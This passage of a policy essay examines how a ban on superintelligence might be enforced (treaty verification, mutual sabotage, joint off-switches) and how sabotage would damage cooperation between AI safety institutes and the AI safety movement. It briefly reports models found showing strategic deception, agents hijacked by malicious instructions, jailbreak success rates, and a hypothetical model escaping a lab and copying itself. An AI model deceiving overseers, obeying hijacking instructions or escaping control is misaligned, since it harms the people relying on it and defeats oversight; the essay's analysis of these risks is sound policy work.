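The draft allows five days for an explanation and one more for inspectors to get in. In those six days, the largest of these clusters could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 20 times the limit and roughly what analysts think training GPT-4 took. Members would usually be too late if they waited for a forbidden training run to begin, but objecting while the cluster or the chip factory was still under construction would give them months or years for sanctions and negotiation.

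The chip supply chain passes through only a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that TSMC needs. Monitors could count chips as they left the factory and follow them to registered sites. Chips sold before the agreement would be harder to track. Sixteen H100s fit into two ordinary servers, which no satellite could find, so the draft relies on sales records, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to trace chips already sold.

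Small clusters matter because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, work that now takes 16 chips five years would take them about two months three years from now. The draft therefore bans research that would make training more efficient. Sabotage is a poor way to enforce that ban, because a few people with ordinary computers could do the research, and destroying their machines would not destroy what they had learned.

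The draft lets members keep their existing chips for permitted uses to preserve the benefits of today's AI, but this also leaves them able to break the agreement quickly. The draft estimates that if countries instead dismantled their chips and chip factories, a government might need a decade or more to start again.

### Mutual threats without a treaty

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher of MIRI examine a world without such a treaty, a scenario they call "Threat of Sabotage". As under MAIM, each country holds back for fear of interference. Whether this lasts depends on how much states can see of one another's projects, how well they can sabotage them, and the "breakout time", or how long a country needs to advance secretly beyond what its rivals will tolerate.

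Rivals have to find the project, decide what to do and stop it within the breakout time. If these steps take two months, one month and one month, a breakout time of six months is long enough but three months is too short. States could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres, much as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. States that already had AI that could automate research might also have to delete it, which rivals would find very hard to verify. The threat of sabotage could also become less effective over time, because defenders learn from each attack which weakness to repair.

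Governments that agree to a halt stop because they think the technology is too dangerous, and they can set conditions for starting again. Mutual threats make governments stop out of fear of each other, and Barnett and Scher point out that two countries could remove that fear by credibly promising not to dominate each other, then rush towards superintelligence for profit.

Both authors favour a halt. They rate mutual threats as carrying a high risk of war and a medium risk of losing control of AI, and a halt as carrying a low risk of both. The low rating for war is plausible only while members comply. Once a member has to enforce the halt against a nuclear power, the halt looks much more like mutual threats.

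Joint off-switches, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as a multilateral form of sabotage, fall between mutual threats and a full halt. Barnett and Scher similarly look for an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers". A large data centre might, for instance, need regular permission from both governments to keep running. A mistaken shutdown would do less harm than a mistaken airstrike, because it would waste some computing time rather than risk killing people.

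A country might still use the switch to slow a rival. The agreement could discourage this by making each use stop training in both countries, which would leave the gap between them unchanged. But only declared data centres would have the switch, so members would still have to rely on sanctions, sabotage and airstrikes against hidden data centres.

### Acting together and acting alone

| | One state acts alone | Members act together |
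|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Its own intelligence, which it may have to keep secret | Inspections and several countries' intelligence |
| Legitimacy | The target can call the attack aggression | A target that signed has accepted the rule |
| Error | One mistaken government is enough | Several governments must make the same mistake |
| Retaliation | The attacker faces it alone | The target would have to take on a coalition |
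| Free-riding | One state pays for a benefit that all share | Members can split the cost, but each may wait for the others |

Requiring states to agree before they attack can greatly reduce the risk of a mistaken attack. Suppose five states can each attack alone, and each has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. If two particular states must both agree, the chance falls to 0.25 per cent.

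Requiring agreement also lets more violators escape. If each of those two states has an 80 per cent chance of recognising a real violation, the chance that both do is 64 per cent, compared with 96 per cent that at least one does. Requiring agreement also prevents fewer wrongful attacks when governments share intelligence, because they then tend to make the same mistakes. Article XII lets any member act alone, which means more wrongful attacks but fewer missed projects. That is reasonable only if a missed project would be far worse than a wrongful attack, as the drafters believe.

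Free-riding is likely to weaken sanctions more than airstrikes. A government convinced that a project could kill everyone would attack it alone if necessary. Sanctions work only if many countries give up trade, and each country is better off leaving that sacrifice to the others. The peaceful measures that should come first may therefore fail even against a target that isn't determined to continue, and members would have to decide sooner whether to use force.

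### Iraq and Iran

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and admit inspectors. Routine inspections had missed the secret nuclear programme that followed the Osirak raid, but the new inspectors uncovered and dismantled it. Iraq obstructed them for years, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days.

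Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq as a precedent for Protective Actions, but it supports them only in part. The US and British governments said that earlier UN resolutions authorised it, and Russia and China disagreed. The inspectors left just before the bombing, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. Soon afterwards, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to spy on Iraq's government.

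Threats of force did more than bombing to get inspectors into Iraqi sites. Iraq opened disputed sites in February 1998 while American forces were gathering nearby, and it readmitted inspectors in November 2002 when an invasion looked likely. The United States still invaded four months later, and investigators then found no stockpiles of banned weapons and no revived nuclear programme. Yudkowsky wants countries to be able to avoid force by obeying the rules, but Iraq was invaded even though it had largely disarmed.

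In Iran's case, an international body judged the evidence, but individual states decided to use force. On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found that Iran had broken its obligations to inspectors. The board did not authorise an attack, but Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States joined in nine days after that.

Before the strikes, inspectors still visited Iran's enrichment plants regularly, although Iran had restricted their work after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal. After the strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency and accused it of preparing the way for the attack. The agency pulled its remaining inspectors out in early July. They returned to some undamaged sites later that year, but by November they had not been able to inspect the bombed enrichment plants or check what had happened to the enriched uranium.

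In both countries, the use of force led to inspectors losing the access that governments needed to judge whether the force had worked. The loss could be worse for AI, because a country that expelled inspectors after an attack could move its surviving chips to small sites and start again from saved model weights, and outsiders would have lost their best means of finding out.

### Whether force helps an agreement or prevents one

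Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to break treaties that are not backed by a threat of force. Hendrycks and Khoja add that wary rivals would probably not even agree to a halt without some way to detect and stop violations.

North Korea is a good example for supporters of enforcement by sabotage. After it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors grew suspicious and demanded access to undeclared sites. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Sanctions punished North Korea but did not stop it. The world has lived with that failure, but a single failure might end a ban on superintelligence. The MIRI draft requires a year's notice of withdrawal and obliges the departing country to give up the means of building superintelligence, but only force could make a determined government comply.

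Critics can reply that most treaties work without airstrikes. Members comply because they benefit, or because they fear that breaking the treaty would bring sanctions and lead others to break it too. Leaders who believed that superintelligence would kill them would need little more reason to comply. Scher and colleagues accept much of this, but say the threat of force is meant for governments that wrongly see a recklessly built superintelligence as a benefit.

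The more serious objection is that members may fear the enforcement clause more than they fear cheating. Daley, drawing on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, warns that a rival can use the same access that reassures it to find weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. The draft calls for countries to gather their chips in a few known buildings, which makes the chips easier to count but also gives any future attacker a list of targets.

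Suppose a government values the agreement at 50 and thinks signing adds a 5 per cent chance each year of a wrongful attack that would cause it a loss of 200. Over ten years, the chance of an attack is about 40 per cent and the expected loss is about 80, so the government does not sign. If better safeguards cut the yearly chance to 2 per cent, the expected loss falls to about 37 and it signs.

The drafters could provide such safeguards by letting any member demand an inspection, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and by forbidding the use of force without the Council's approval unless the danger was immediate. But while the Council consists of only the United States and China, it could never authorise force against either of them, the two countries most likely to build superintelligence. A larger Council that voted without the accused member would solve this problem. But the United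 States and China would have to accept being outvoted on a matter of national survival, which neither has to accept in the UN Security Council, where both hold vetoes.

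## Effects on cooperation between AI safety institutes

Rival states that signed an agreement on AI would need technical experts whose findings both sides believed. The most likely candidates work at AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. These institutes rely on developers and foreign governments to reveal things they would rather keep private. Developers and governments would have reason to reveal less if they thought the institutes' findings were helping someone plan an attack.

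### How a safety test can help an attacker

Testing a model's cyber abilities produces a score, a record of everything the model tried, the prompts and software that got the best performance out of it, and a list of the safeguards that failed. A developer can use all this to improve the model, but some of it would also interest an intelligence agency.

Test scores show which models are good enough to use in a spying or sabotage operation. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the best American models did so in six or seven.

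Other results point to weak targets. In September 2025 the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported on AI agents built with models from DeepSeek. Even those using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American agents to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents ran malware and gave away passwords. DeepSeek's customers can treat this result as a warning, but a spy agency could also use it to help break into a Chinese company whose staff use such agents.

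Institutes that work closely with a developer also learn how it protects itself. In 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. If CAISI found similar flaws in a Chinese product, American officials would have to choose between disclosing them and keeping them for later use.

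An institute's findings can reach an attacker without any secret channel. Anyone can read what the institute publishes, and it may send the sensitive details to its government's cyber defenders. Britain's GCHQ, which includes the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and America's NSA both defend networks at home and break into foreign ones. A weakness reported to the NCSC as a danger to British hospitals could therefore reach others at GCHQ who are looking for a way into a foreign laboratory.

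Nobody has publicly shown that either country has used an institute's findings in this way. Intelligence agencies can also run their own tests, as the NSA now does for AI models' cyber abilities. They would gain little from an institute's results on a model that anyone can download, and more from its access to unreleased models.

### The institutes and their links to intelligence agencies

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute had links to the intelligence agencies before the renaming, as GCHQ's director sat on the advisory board of the taskforce it grew out of. When ministers announced the new name, they said the institute would work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

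The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department. The department told CAISI to lead unclassified tests for national security risks and to work with other agencies, including intelligence agencies. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan also directs it to evaluate advanced Chinese models and publish the results.

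These links improve the tests because civilian researchers need advice from people who know how real attackers work, such as those at the NCSC, which reviewed the December 2026 cyber test. But a foreign official can't easily tell whether the testers also pass knowledge to the hackers.

Both institutes belong to a network that ten members have founded or joined since 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

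The network mostly shares methods. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first joint guidance, which covers how to choose tests, compare results and bring out a model's full abilities. Members still have national aims. In February, CAISI (2026) promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

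China is not a member, although it has people who could contribute. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) studied as a counterpart to the institutes, includes Tsinghua University and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. In July 2025 the lab tested 18 models for seven kinds of extreme risk. It found biological and chemical risks in most of them and signs of strategic deception in several, according to *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's.

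Beijing is also creating its own international bodies. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as part of a Chinese bid to set the rules for AI. Two sets of institutions could still exchange findings, but testers from both countries would have fewer routine meetings at which to get to know one another.

### American tests of Chinese models, and Beijing's response

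CAISI's report on DeepSeek contains findings useful to safety researchers. When attacked with a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The report also compares prices, tracks how widely people use Chinese models, and counts how often DeepSeek repeats Communist Party narratives. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, introduced it as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed American dominance. DeepSeek's engineers could learn from the safety findings but would have good reason to see the report as part of a commercial contest.

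The assessment of Kimi K3, which covered only cyber abilities, shows how much testers depend on a developer's help. UK AISI and CAISI tested the leading American models with their outer safeguards switched off, to measure the most those models could do. The institutes could run only some of their tests on K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. K3 was clearly weaker than the best American models, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, whereas the public versions of the American models have safeguards switched on.

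Chinese officials have complained much more loudly about American officials' accusations that Chinese companies engage in unauthorized distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. On 8 September 2026 the NSA and two other agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns". The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) reported that the next day the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the report, denied that China's progress depended on such methods and called for more cooperation. China also threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress its companies, according to the Associated Press (2026).

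Beijing had taken a similar tone in February 2025, months before CAISI published its tests, when the foreign ministry answered a question about DeepSeek by objecting to overstretched ideas of national security, according to MLex's *China opposes ideological divisions, national security overreach on DeepSeek* (2025). Some Chinese commentators distrust American risk research in general. When Huxiu (2026), a Chinese news site, published a translation of a CNAS report on the dangers of Chinese AI, its editors described those dangers in their introduction as arguments for suppressing China.

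In Washington, security concerns about Chinese models are turning into policy. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which has a classified annex, warns that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss. A Chinese developer that gave CAISI more access could expect Congress to treat the results as evidence for restrictions.

There is very little direct evidence that fear of hacking or sabotage has reduced sharing between institutes. The first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, failed for other reasons. The United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent diplomats who wanted to discuss export controls (Singer, 2026, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*). According to an opinion column on QOSHE, Beijing often suspects American risk-reduction proposals of being "veiled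 attempts to constrain China's rise", but that suspicion concerns export controls and influence as much as attacks. Canada's institute recommends withholding sensitive test details, but its stated reasons are misuse and contaminated test data.

An institute that withheld a finding because it distrusted a partner's spies would probably not say so. Better evidence comes from other fields in which people learned that an intelligence agency had used a trusted activity for its own purposes.

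### Three earlier losses of trust

In 2011 the CIA recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination drive in Abbottabad in order to get DNA from the house where it suspected Osama bin Laden was living. The drive apparently failed to get the DNA, and newspapers revealed the ruse in July, two months after American forces killed bin Laden.

The Taliban used the story to discredit vaccinators. Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann compared children born before and after the disclosure and found that vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39 per cent in districts with strong support for Islamist parties, relative to districts with weak support. Militants also killed many vaccinators and, in 2012, banned polio vaccination in Waziristan, although the fighting and American drone strikes contributed to the bans too. Polio cases in Pakistan rose from 58 in 2012 to 306 in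 2014. In 2014 the White House announced that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes for its operations.

Institutes are unlikely to suffer a collapse on that scale, because they deal with specialists who can often check a finding themselves, as parents in Pakistan could not. But the suspicion in Pakistan also fell on vaccinators who had nothing to do with the CIA. If American spies used a safety test as cover, a Chinese laboratory might turn away testers from Singapore and Kenya as well.

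The UN weapons inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s relied on governments for staff and intelligence. Because Iraq kept moving evidence, the inspectors also asked for help intercepting its communications. In March 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that the United States had hidden listening equipment in the inspectors' monitoring system without telling them. This gave Iraq evidence for its years-old accusation that the inspectors were spying.

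The UN replaced the organisation at the end of 1999. The new body employed its inspectors directly, and its chairman, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in return. Even so, Iraq did not admit the inspectors until it faced invasion.

This is the closest parallel for foreign experts who visit an AI developer, since they too would see secrets useful for both verification and attack. It is a weaker guide to how allied institutes would behave, because relations with Iraq were already bad before the disclosure. The disclosure did make Iraq's refusals easier to defend.

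In 2006 the US standards agency NIST approved several methods for generating the random numbers that encryption needs. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose certain values in it might be able to predict its output and so read encrypted messages. In September 2013 newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden pointed to a deliberate back door. NIST told people to stop using the method and later withdrew it.

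The distrust spread to the NSA's other work, even among American allies. In 2017 Reuters reported that experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel were resisting two new NSA encryption methods, Simon and Speck. Delegates to the International Organization for Standardization rejected both in 2018, though the critics had no proof of a flaw in either.

NIST recovered much of its standing. It ran an open competition for encryption that could withstand quantum computers, and researchers around the world publicly tried to break the candidates. NIST published the first standards in 2024. China began collecting proposals for its own standards in 2025.

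CAISI belongs to NIST, so this history applies to it more directly than the other two do. It suggests that allies would still accept CAISI's methods if they could check them. They would be less likely to accept its results for unreleased models, because outside experts could not repeat the tests.

### Cooperation that survives rivalry and spying

Governments can share secrets with partners that spy on them. The 2013 Snowden leaks revealed that the NSA had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. Germany's foreign intelligence service kept working with the NSA, though it stopped passing on some intercepted internet data for several months in 2015. Four of the ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes (Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States) also belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. If one of them used a safety finding in a spying or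 sabotage operation and the others found out, they might be angry but keep cooperating.

Allies sometimes object to how a partner uses the information they share. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it thought American strikes on them were illegal. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the story false. If CNN was right, a government can limit sharing with its closest ally even when it trusts that ally to keep secrets. An AI safety institute might do the same if its government considered an ally's sabotage of a foreign AI project unlawful.

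The United States and China have much less existing cooperation to rely on, but in September 2026 they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical announcements. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI of all kinds, and China calls them the "AI Dialogue". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

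The agreement came less than three weeks after the NSA publicly accused Chinese companies of stealing from American models. Those accusations did not prevent a narrow arrangement that both governments wanted. It is harder to guess how they would have reacted to discovering sabotage, since it would have damaged something the victim valued and might have looked like the start of a larger attack.

Experts disagree about how much trust the US and China need to set up a channel for AI incidents. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says such a channel does not require strategic trust, because the two countries would only be acknowledging that both are vulnerable. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group expects the substance of the talks to come "only after mutual trust is built". They may both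 be right, since Sun is describing a way to send warnings and Chen is thinking of subjects such as AI weapons and distillation.

Governments can also set up a channel and then not use it. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* notes that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a collision between military aircraft in 2001. A newer defence link needs 48 hours' notice for a call, and China did not use it during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. By mid-November 2026 neither government had said publicly who would staff the AI channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

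*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, gives more reason for hope. It finds that the United States and China have kept up talks on shared risks when the meetings were regular, the subject was narrow and both sides got something useful from them. Its main example is the talks between the two countries' navies and air forces on avoiding accidents at sea.

### Which kinds of sharing depend on trust

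Suppose that sharing a piece of information brings a gain *B* if the recipient uses it for safety and a loss *L* if the recipient uses it for an attack, and that *p* is the chance of an attack. Sharing is worthwhile on average if

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

For general advice on how to run a test, *B* might be 10 and *L* only 2, so sharing is worthwhile unless the chance of misuse is above 83 per cent. For an unfixed weakness, *B* might also be 10 but *L* could be 190, which lowers the limit to 5 per cent. If discovering a sabotage operation raised the estimated chance of misuse from 3 to 20 per cent, the institutes would stop sharing unfixed weaknesses but continue to share general advice.

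| What one side shares | What an attacker could do with it | How much trust it needs |
|---|---|---|
| General advice on testing | Very little | Almost none |
| Results for a model anyone can download | Choose a tool or a weak target | Little, because others can repeat the test |
| Results for an unreleased model | Learn how far the developer has got | A lot, because outsiders cannot check them |
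| Weaknesses that nobody has fixed | Break into systems that use the model | A great deal |
| Warning of an incident | Exploit the confusion | Some, and at short notice |

Supporters of US-China cooperation already keep their proposals near the top of this table. The Foreign Affairs essay *America and China Can Make AI Safer* proposes that the two countries discuss how to look for dangers without revealing exactly what they find. Singer would also withhold the prompts that testers use to make models reveal sensitive data. The separation is imperfect, because learning to test for a dangerous ability can help a developer build it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. For example, a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would be worth giving to an adversary.

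Exposing a sabotage programme today would destroy little existing cooperation between American and Chinese testers, because they share little that depends on trust. The larger loss would come later, if they needed to exchange methods for controlling much more capable systems, because in an emergency governments can't quickly build the contacts that make such exchanges easier. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) finds that earlier contacts helped the United States cooperate with the Soviet Union on devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, while a lack of contacts hindered sharing with China and Pakistan, even though the circumstances favoured it.

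Allied institutes have more to lose immediately, because they already test models together and could share results for unreleased ones. A European company might let the British institute examine its next model but refuse if it thought the results would reach an agency that attacks AI projects. It is unknown whether companies have considered this risk, and American and British companies may trust their own governments enough not to worry about it.

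Sabotage would be particularly damaging to the sharing of incident warnings. If a model escaped from a Chinese laboratory, officials there would have to tell the Americans roughly what it could do and where it was running. If they had recently found American intruders in a data centre, they might suspect that the United States had caused the escape, or that it would use the search for the model to get into more of their networks. They might then wait until they were certain before giving the warning. If the number of copies of the model were growing by 25 per cent a day, a three-day delay would nearly double it.

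## What endorsing sabotage costs the AI safety movement

The AI safety movement is a loose collection of researchers, think tanks and campaign groups who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. It cannot sabotage a foreign project itself, but some of its members have urged governments to prepare for sabotage or to use it as a last resort. Even if no government follows this advice, giving it could make the public and researchers abroad trust the movement less.

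### What different groups have endorsed

People can predict that states will sabotage one another's AI projects without wanting it to happen. Delaney, for instance, mostly treats MAIM as a forecast. Others want states to have the capability, hoping the threat will deter rivals without being carried out. A few also want states to use it under certain conditions.

The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, supports having the capability for attacks but does not call for them. Its advocacy arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, was blunter. In the fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, executive director Varun Krovi calls the paper "a call to action" and "not a theoretical exercise".

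Supporters of MAIM cannot easily back the capability for sabotage and stay neutral about its use, because a threat deters only if the rival believes it. They don't have to want an attack today, but they do have to want a government that would order one if the threat failed. Yudkowsky accepted a similar point about his own proposal in 2023, when he said that threatening force and never having to use it was not very different morally from using it.

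MIRI, where Yudkowsky works, rejects MAIM as unstable and supports force only to enforce an international ban on superintelligence. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky says it would be beneath his dignity to pretend that such a ban did not involve force.

PauseAI, a campaign group founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Its essay *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* commits the group to democratic, lawful and peaceful methods. The essay covers how campaigners should behave, not what governments should do if a country refused to pause. Supporters of enforcement can object that an unenforced pause would restrain only the most conscientious developers. But people who would never bomb a data centre themselves may think it no better to ask their government to do it.

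Other critics object to treating AI as a contest between nations. *Please don't win the AI race*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, many of whom work on AI safety, criticizes the United States for preparing to do "whatever it takes" to keep its lead. Its examples include greater secrecy in the industry and first steps towards an AI-powered military. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that competition between the United States and China has held back an international framework for safe AI.

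### How a planning exercise became a call to bomb

The reception of CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* in September 2026 is a useful test of whether audiences notice these differences. Its author, Jacob Stokes, is a former White House official and, according to his CNAS profile, deputy director of the think tank's Indo-Pacific Security Program. He does not speak for the AI safety movement, and his report is mainly about the balance of power.

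The report's summary recommends rehearsing an intervention and doesn't mention strikes, but the full text discusses cyberattacks and military strikes on Chinese data centres, including strikes before China has AGI. At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said American agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He also acknowledged that strikes could lead to a general war.

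Strikes had been raised as an option, but many journalists reported them as a recommendation. Wilkins wrote sarcastically that Stokes had a "brilliant idea" for flattening the competition. *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), from the German technology site WinFuture, called it a crazy proposal. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, also included the story in its database of AI incidents, under the title *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*. An AI system wrote that entry, and the OECD does not present it as an official view.

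| Source | What it says the United States should do |
|---|---|
| CNAS, summary | Hold an exercise on when and how to intervene |
| Wilkins, headline | Consider military strikes |
| OECD database, headline | Carry out the strikes a think tank "proposes" |
| WinFuture, headline | Bomb China's AGI data centres |

Headlines are better evidence of what editors think than of what readers think, and the available polling does not measure support for attacking foreign AI projects. Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) cites a March NBC News poll in which 26 per cent of American voters had a positive view of AI and 46 per cent a negative one. It also cites a Gallup poll in which the share of Generation Z who felt angry about AI rose from 22 to 31 per cent in a year. Someone who fears losing a job to AI may still strongly oppose bombing a Chinese data centre.

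Researchers could test whether careful wording protects advocates. They could show one group a forecast of sabotage, a second an argument for building the capability, and a third an argument for using it, then ask each group what the speaker wants the government to do. If all three gave similar answers, careful wording would offer little protection.

### Association with violence

Yudkowsky's 2023 article caused similar confusion. Some readers thought he wanted nuclear strikes, and others accused him of calling for violence. He replied that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, and that he had stated the downside openly so that critics could argue it was too great.

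Some people close to the movement objected to Yudkowsky's plan. A commenter on an effective altruism forum's copy of his article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, supported an earlier Israeli attack but called the plan an "unprecedented sanctioning of force". The commenter pointed out that nuclear weapons had spread much less than many experts feared, although no treaty required its members to bomb anyone suspected of having a reactor.

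The accusation became more serious on 10 April 2026, when someone attacked the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with an incendiary weapon. Police arrested a 20-year-old suspect. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and said the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest single funder, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

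*Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes the argument over who was to blame. PauseAI said the suspect never explicitly called for violence in his messages, though in one he wrote that it was "time to actually act". Stop AI, a smaller group that protests at AI companies, said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher critical of both groups, argued that constant warnings of imminent extinction, including Yudkowsky's, can radicalise anxious young people. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology.

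Weiss-Blatt blamed predictions of extinction, not proposals for airstrikes or sabotage. She would probably have criticised the movement even if nobody in it had mentioned bombing a data centre. But endorsing state sabotage makes the charge harder to answer, because a hostile journalist can quote a line about airstrikes and leave out the treaty proposal it belongs to.

### State force and private attacks

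Yudkowsky's main defence is that lawful force, which people can avoid by obeying the rules, differs from private violence. In 2023 he gave the example of a city councillor who enforces planning rules that Yudkowsky thinks are wrong. He would not endorse shooting the councillor, although he accepts that the rules are also backed by force. Something similar happened in April 2026, when someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who backed a new data centre, days before the attack on Altman's home (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

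PauseAI has a simpler rule for its own members. It says it rejects personal attacks because they are unethical, not only because they would harm its cause. That reason still applies if an activist becomes convinced that violence would work, but it does not settle what states may do.

The appeal to law works best against a treaty member that has agreed to inspections and to force as a last resort. It is weaker against a country that never signed, because other countries cannot make an airstrike on it lawful by agreeing among themselves. It is weaker still for the covert sabotage on the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder, because a company whose training run keeps failing for unexplained reasons cannot easily tell which rule it has broken or how to make the attacks stop. To use Yudkowsky's defence, advocates of MAIM need public red lines, which governments have not yet agreed on.

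### How China reacted

Chinese commentators mostly treated the CNAS report as evidence about American power. Guancha (2026), a nationalist news site, said that a think tank's report is not government policy but that openly discussing strikes poisons the atmosphere. It also quoted an American critic, William Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight, who called the idea extremely reckless.

Hu Xijin (2026), a former editor of the state-run *Global Times*, called for a much stronger response in an essay on the news site Ifeng. He wrote that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and respond by hitting American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, as well as targets in the United States. He also urged Chinese think tanks to publish equally forceful proposals and repeated an older demand that China quickly build more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads.

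Hu said he was writing as a private citizen and did not want war. He argued that firm resolve and thorough preparation would make a military showdown less likely, and defenders of MAIM justify preparing for sabotage in the same way. But the punishment he threatened went far beyond any AI project. An American proposal to deter China's AI work had prompted a Chinese proposal to deter the United States, with nuclear weapons in the background.

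The reaction most relevant to safety researchers came from Peng Jiahao of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. He told Kankan News (2026) that Americans were turning AGI into a weapon by treating it like nuclear arms. He expects AGI to be a foundation for almost all future technology, as the internet is today. His objection also applies to MAIM, which uses nuclear vocabulary. A Chinese scientist who agreed with him might still discuss safety tests with the Center for AI Safety, but would find it harder to justify doing so to an employer or a government official.

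None of these commentators mentioned a Chinese researcher or institute ending a collaboration. The Taiwanese site Yam News (2026) noted that the uproar came at a very bad time, because Washington and Beijing were preparing their first formal talks on AI safety. It did not stop official diplomacy, since the two governments still reached their September agreement on AI. Private contacts between researchers may be more fragile, and there is little evidence when someone quietly avoids a meeting.

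Chinese readers also had little reason to blame the AI safety movement, because Hu presented Stokes as part of an American circle determined to preserve US dominance. A similar report from a leading safety organisation might do less damage to relations between governments but more to the movement's contacts in China.

### Losing control of the argument

People who warn officials about superintelligence cannot choose which part of the warning the officials will act on. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how ideas about AGI spread among American policymakers after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Some of the people involved had studied catastrophic risks, such as Jason Matheny, formerly of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It became popular to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance.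 Combined with rivalry with China, these beliefs led to a strategy of doing everything possible to stop China from building AGI first.

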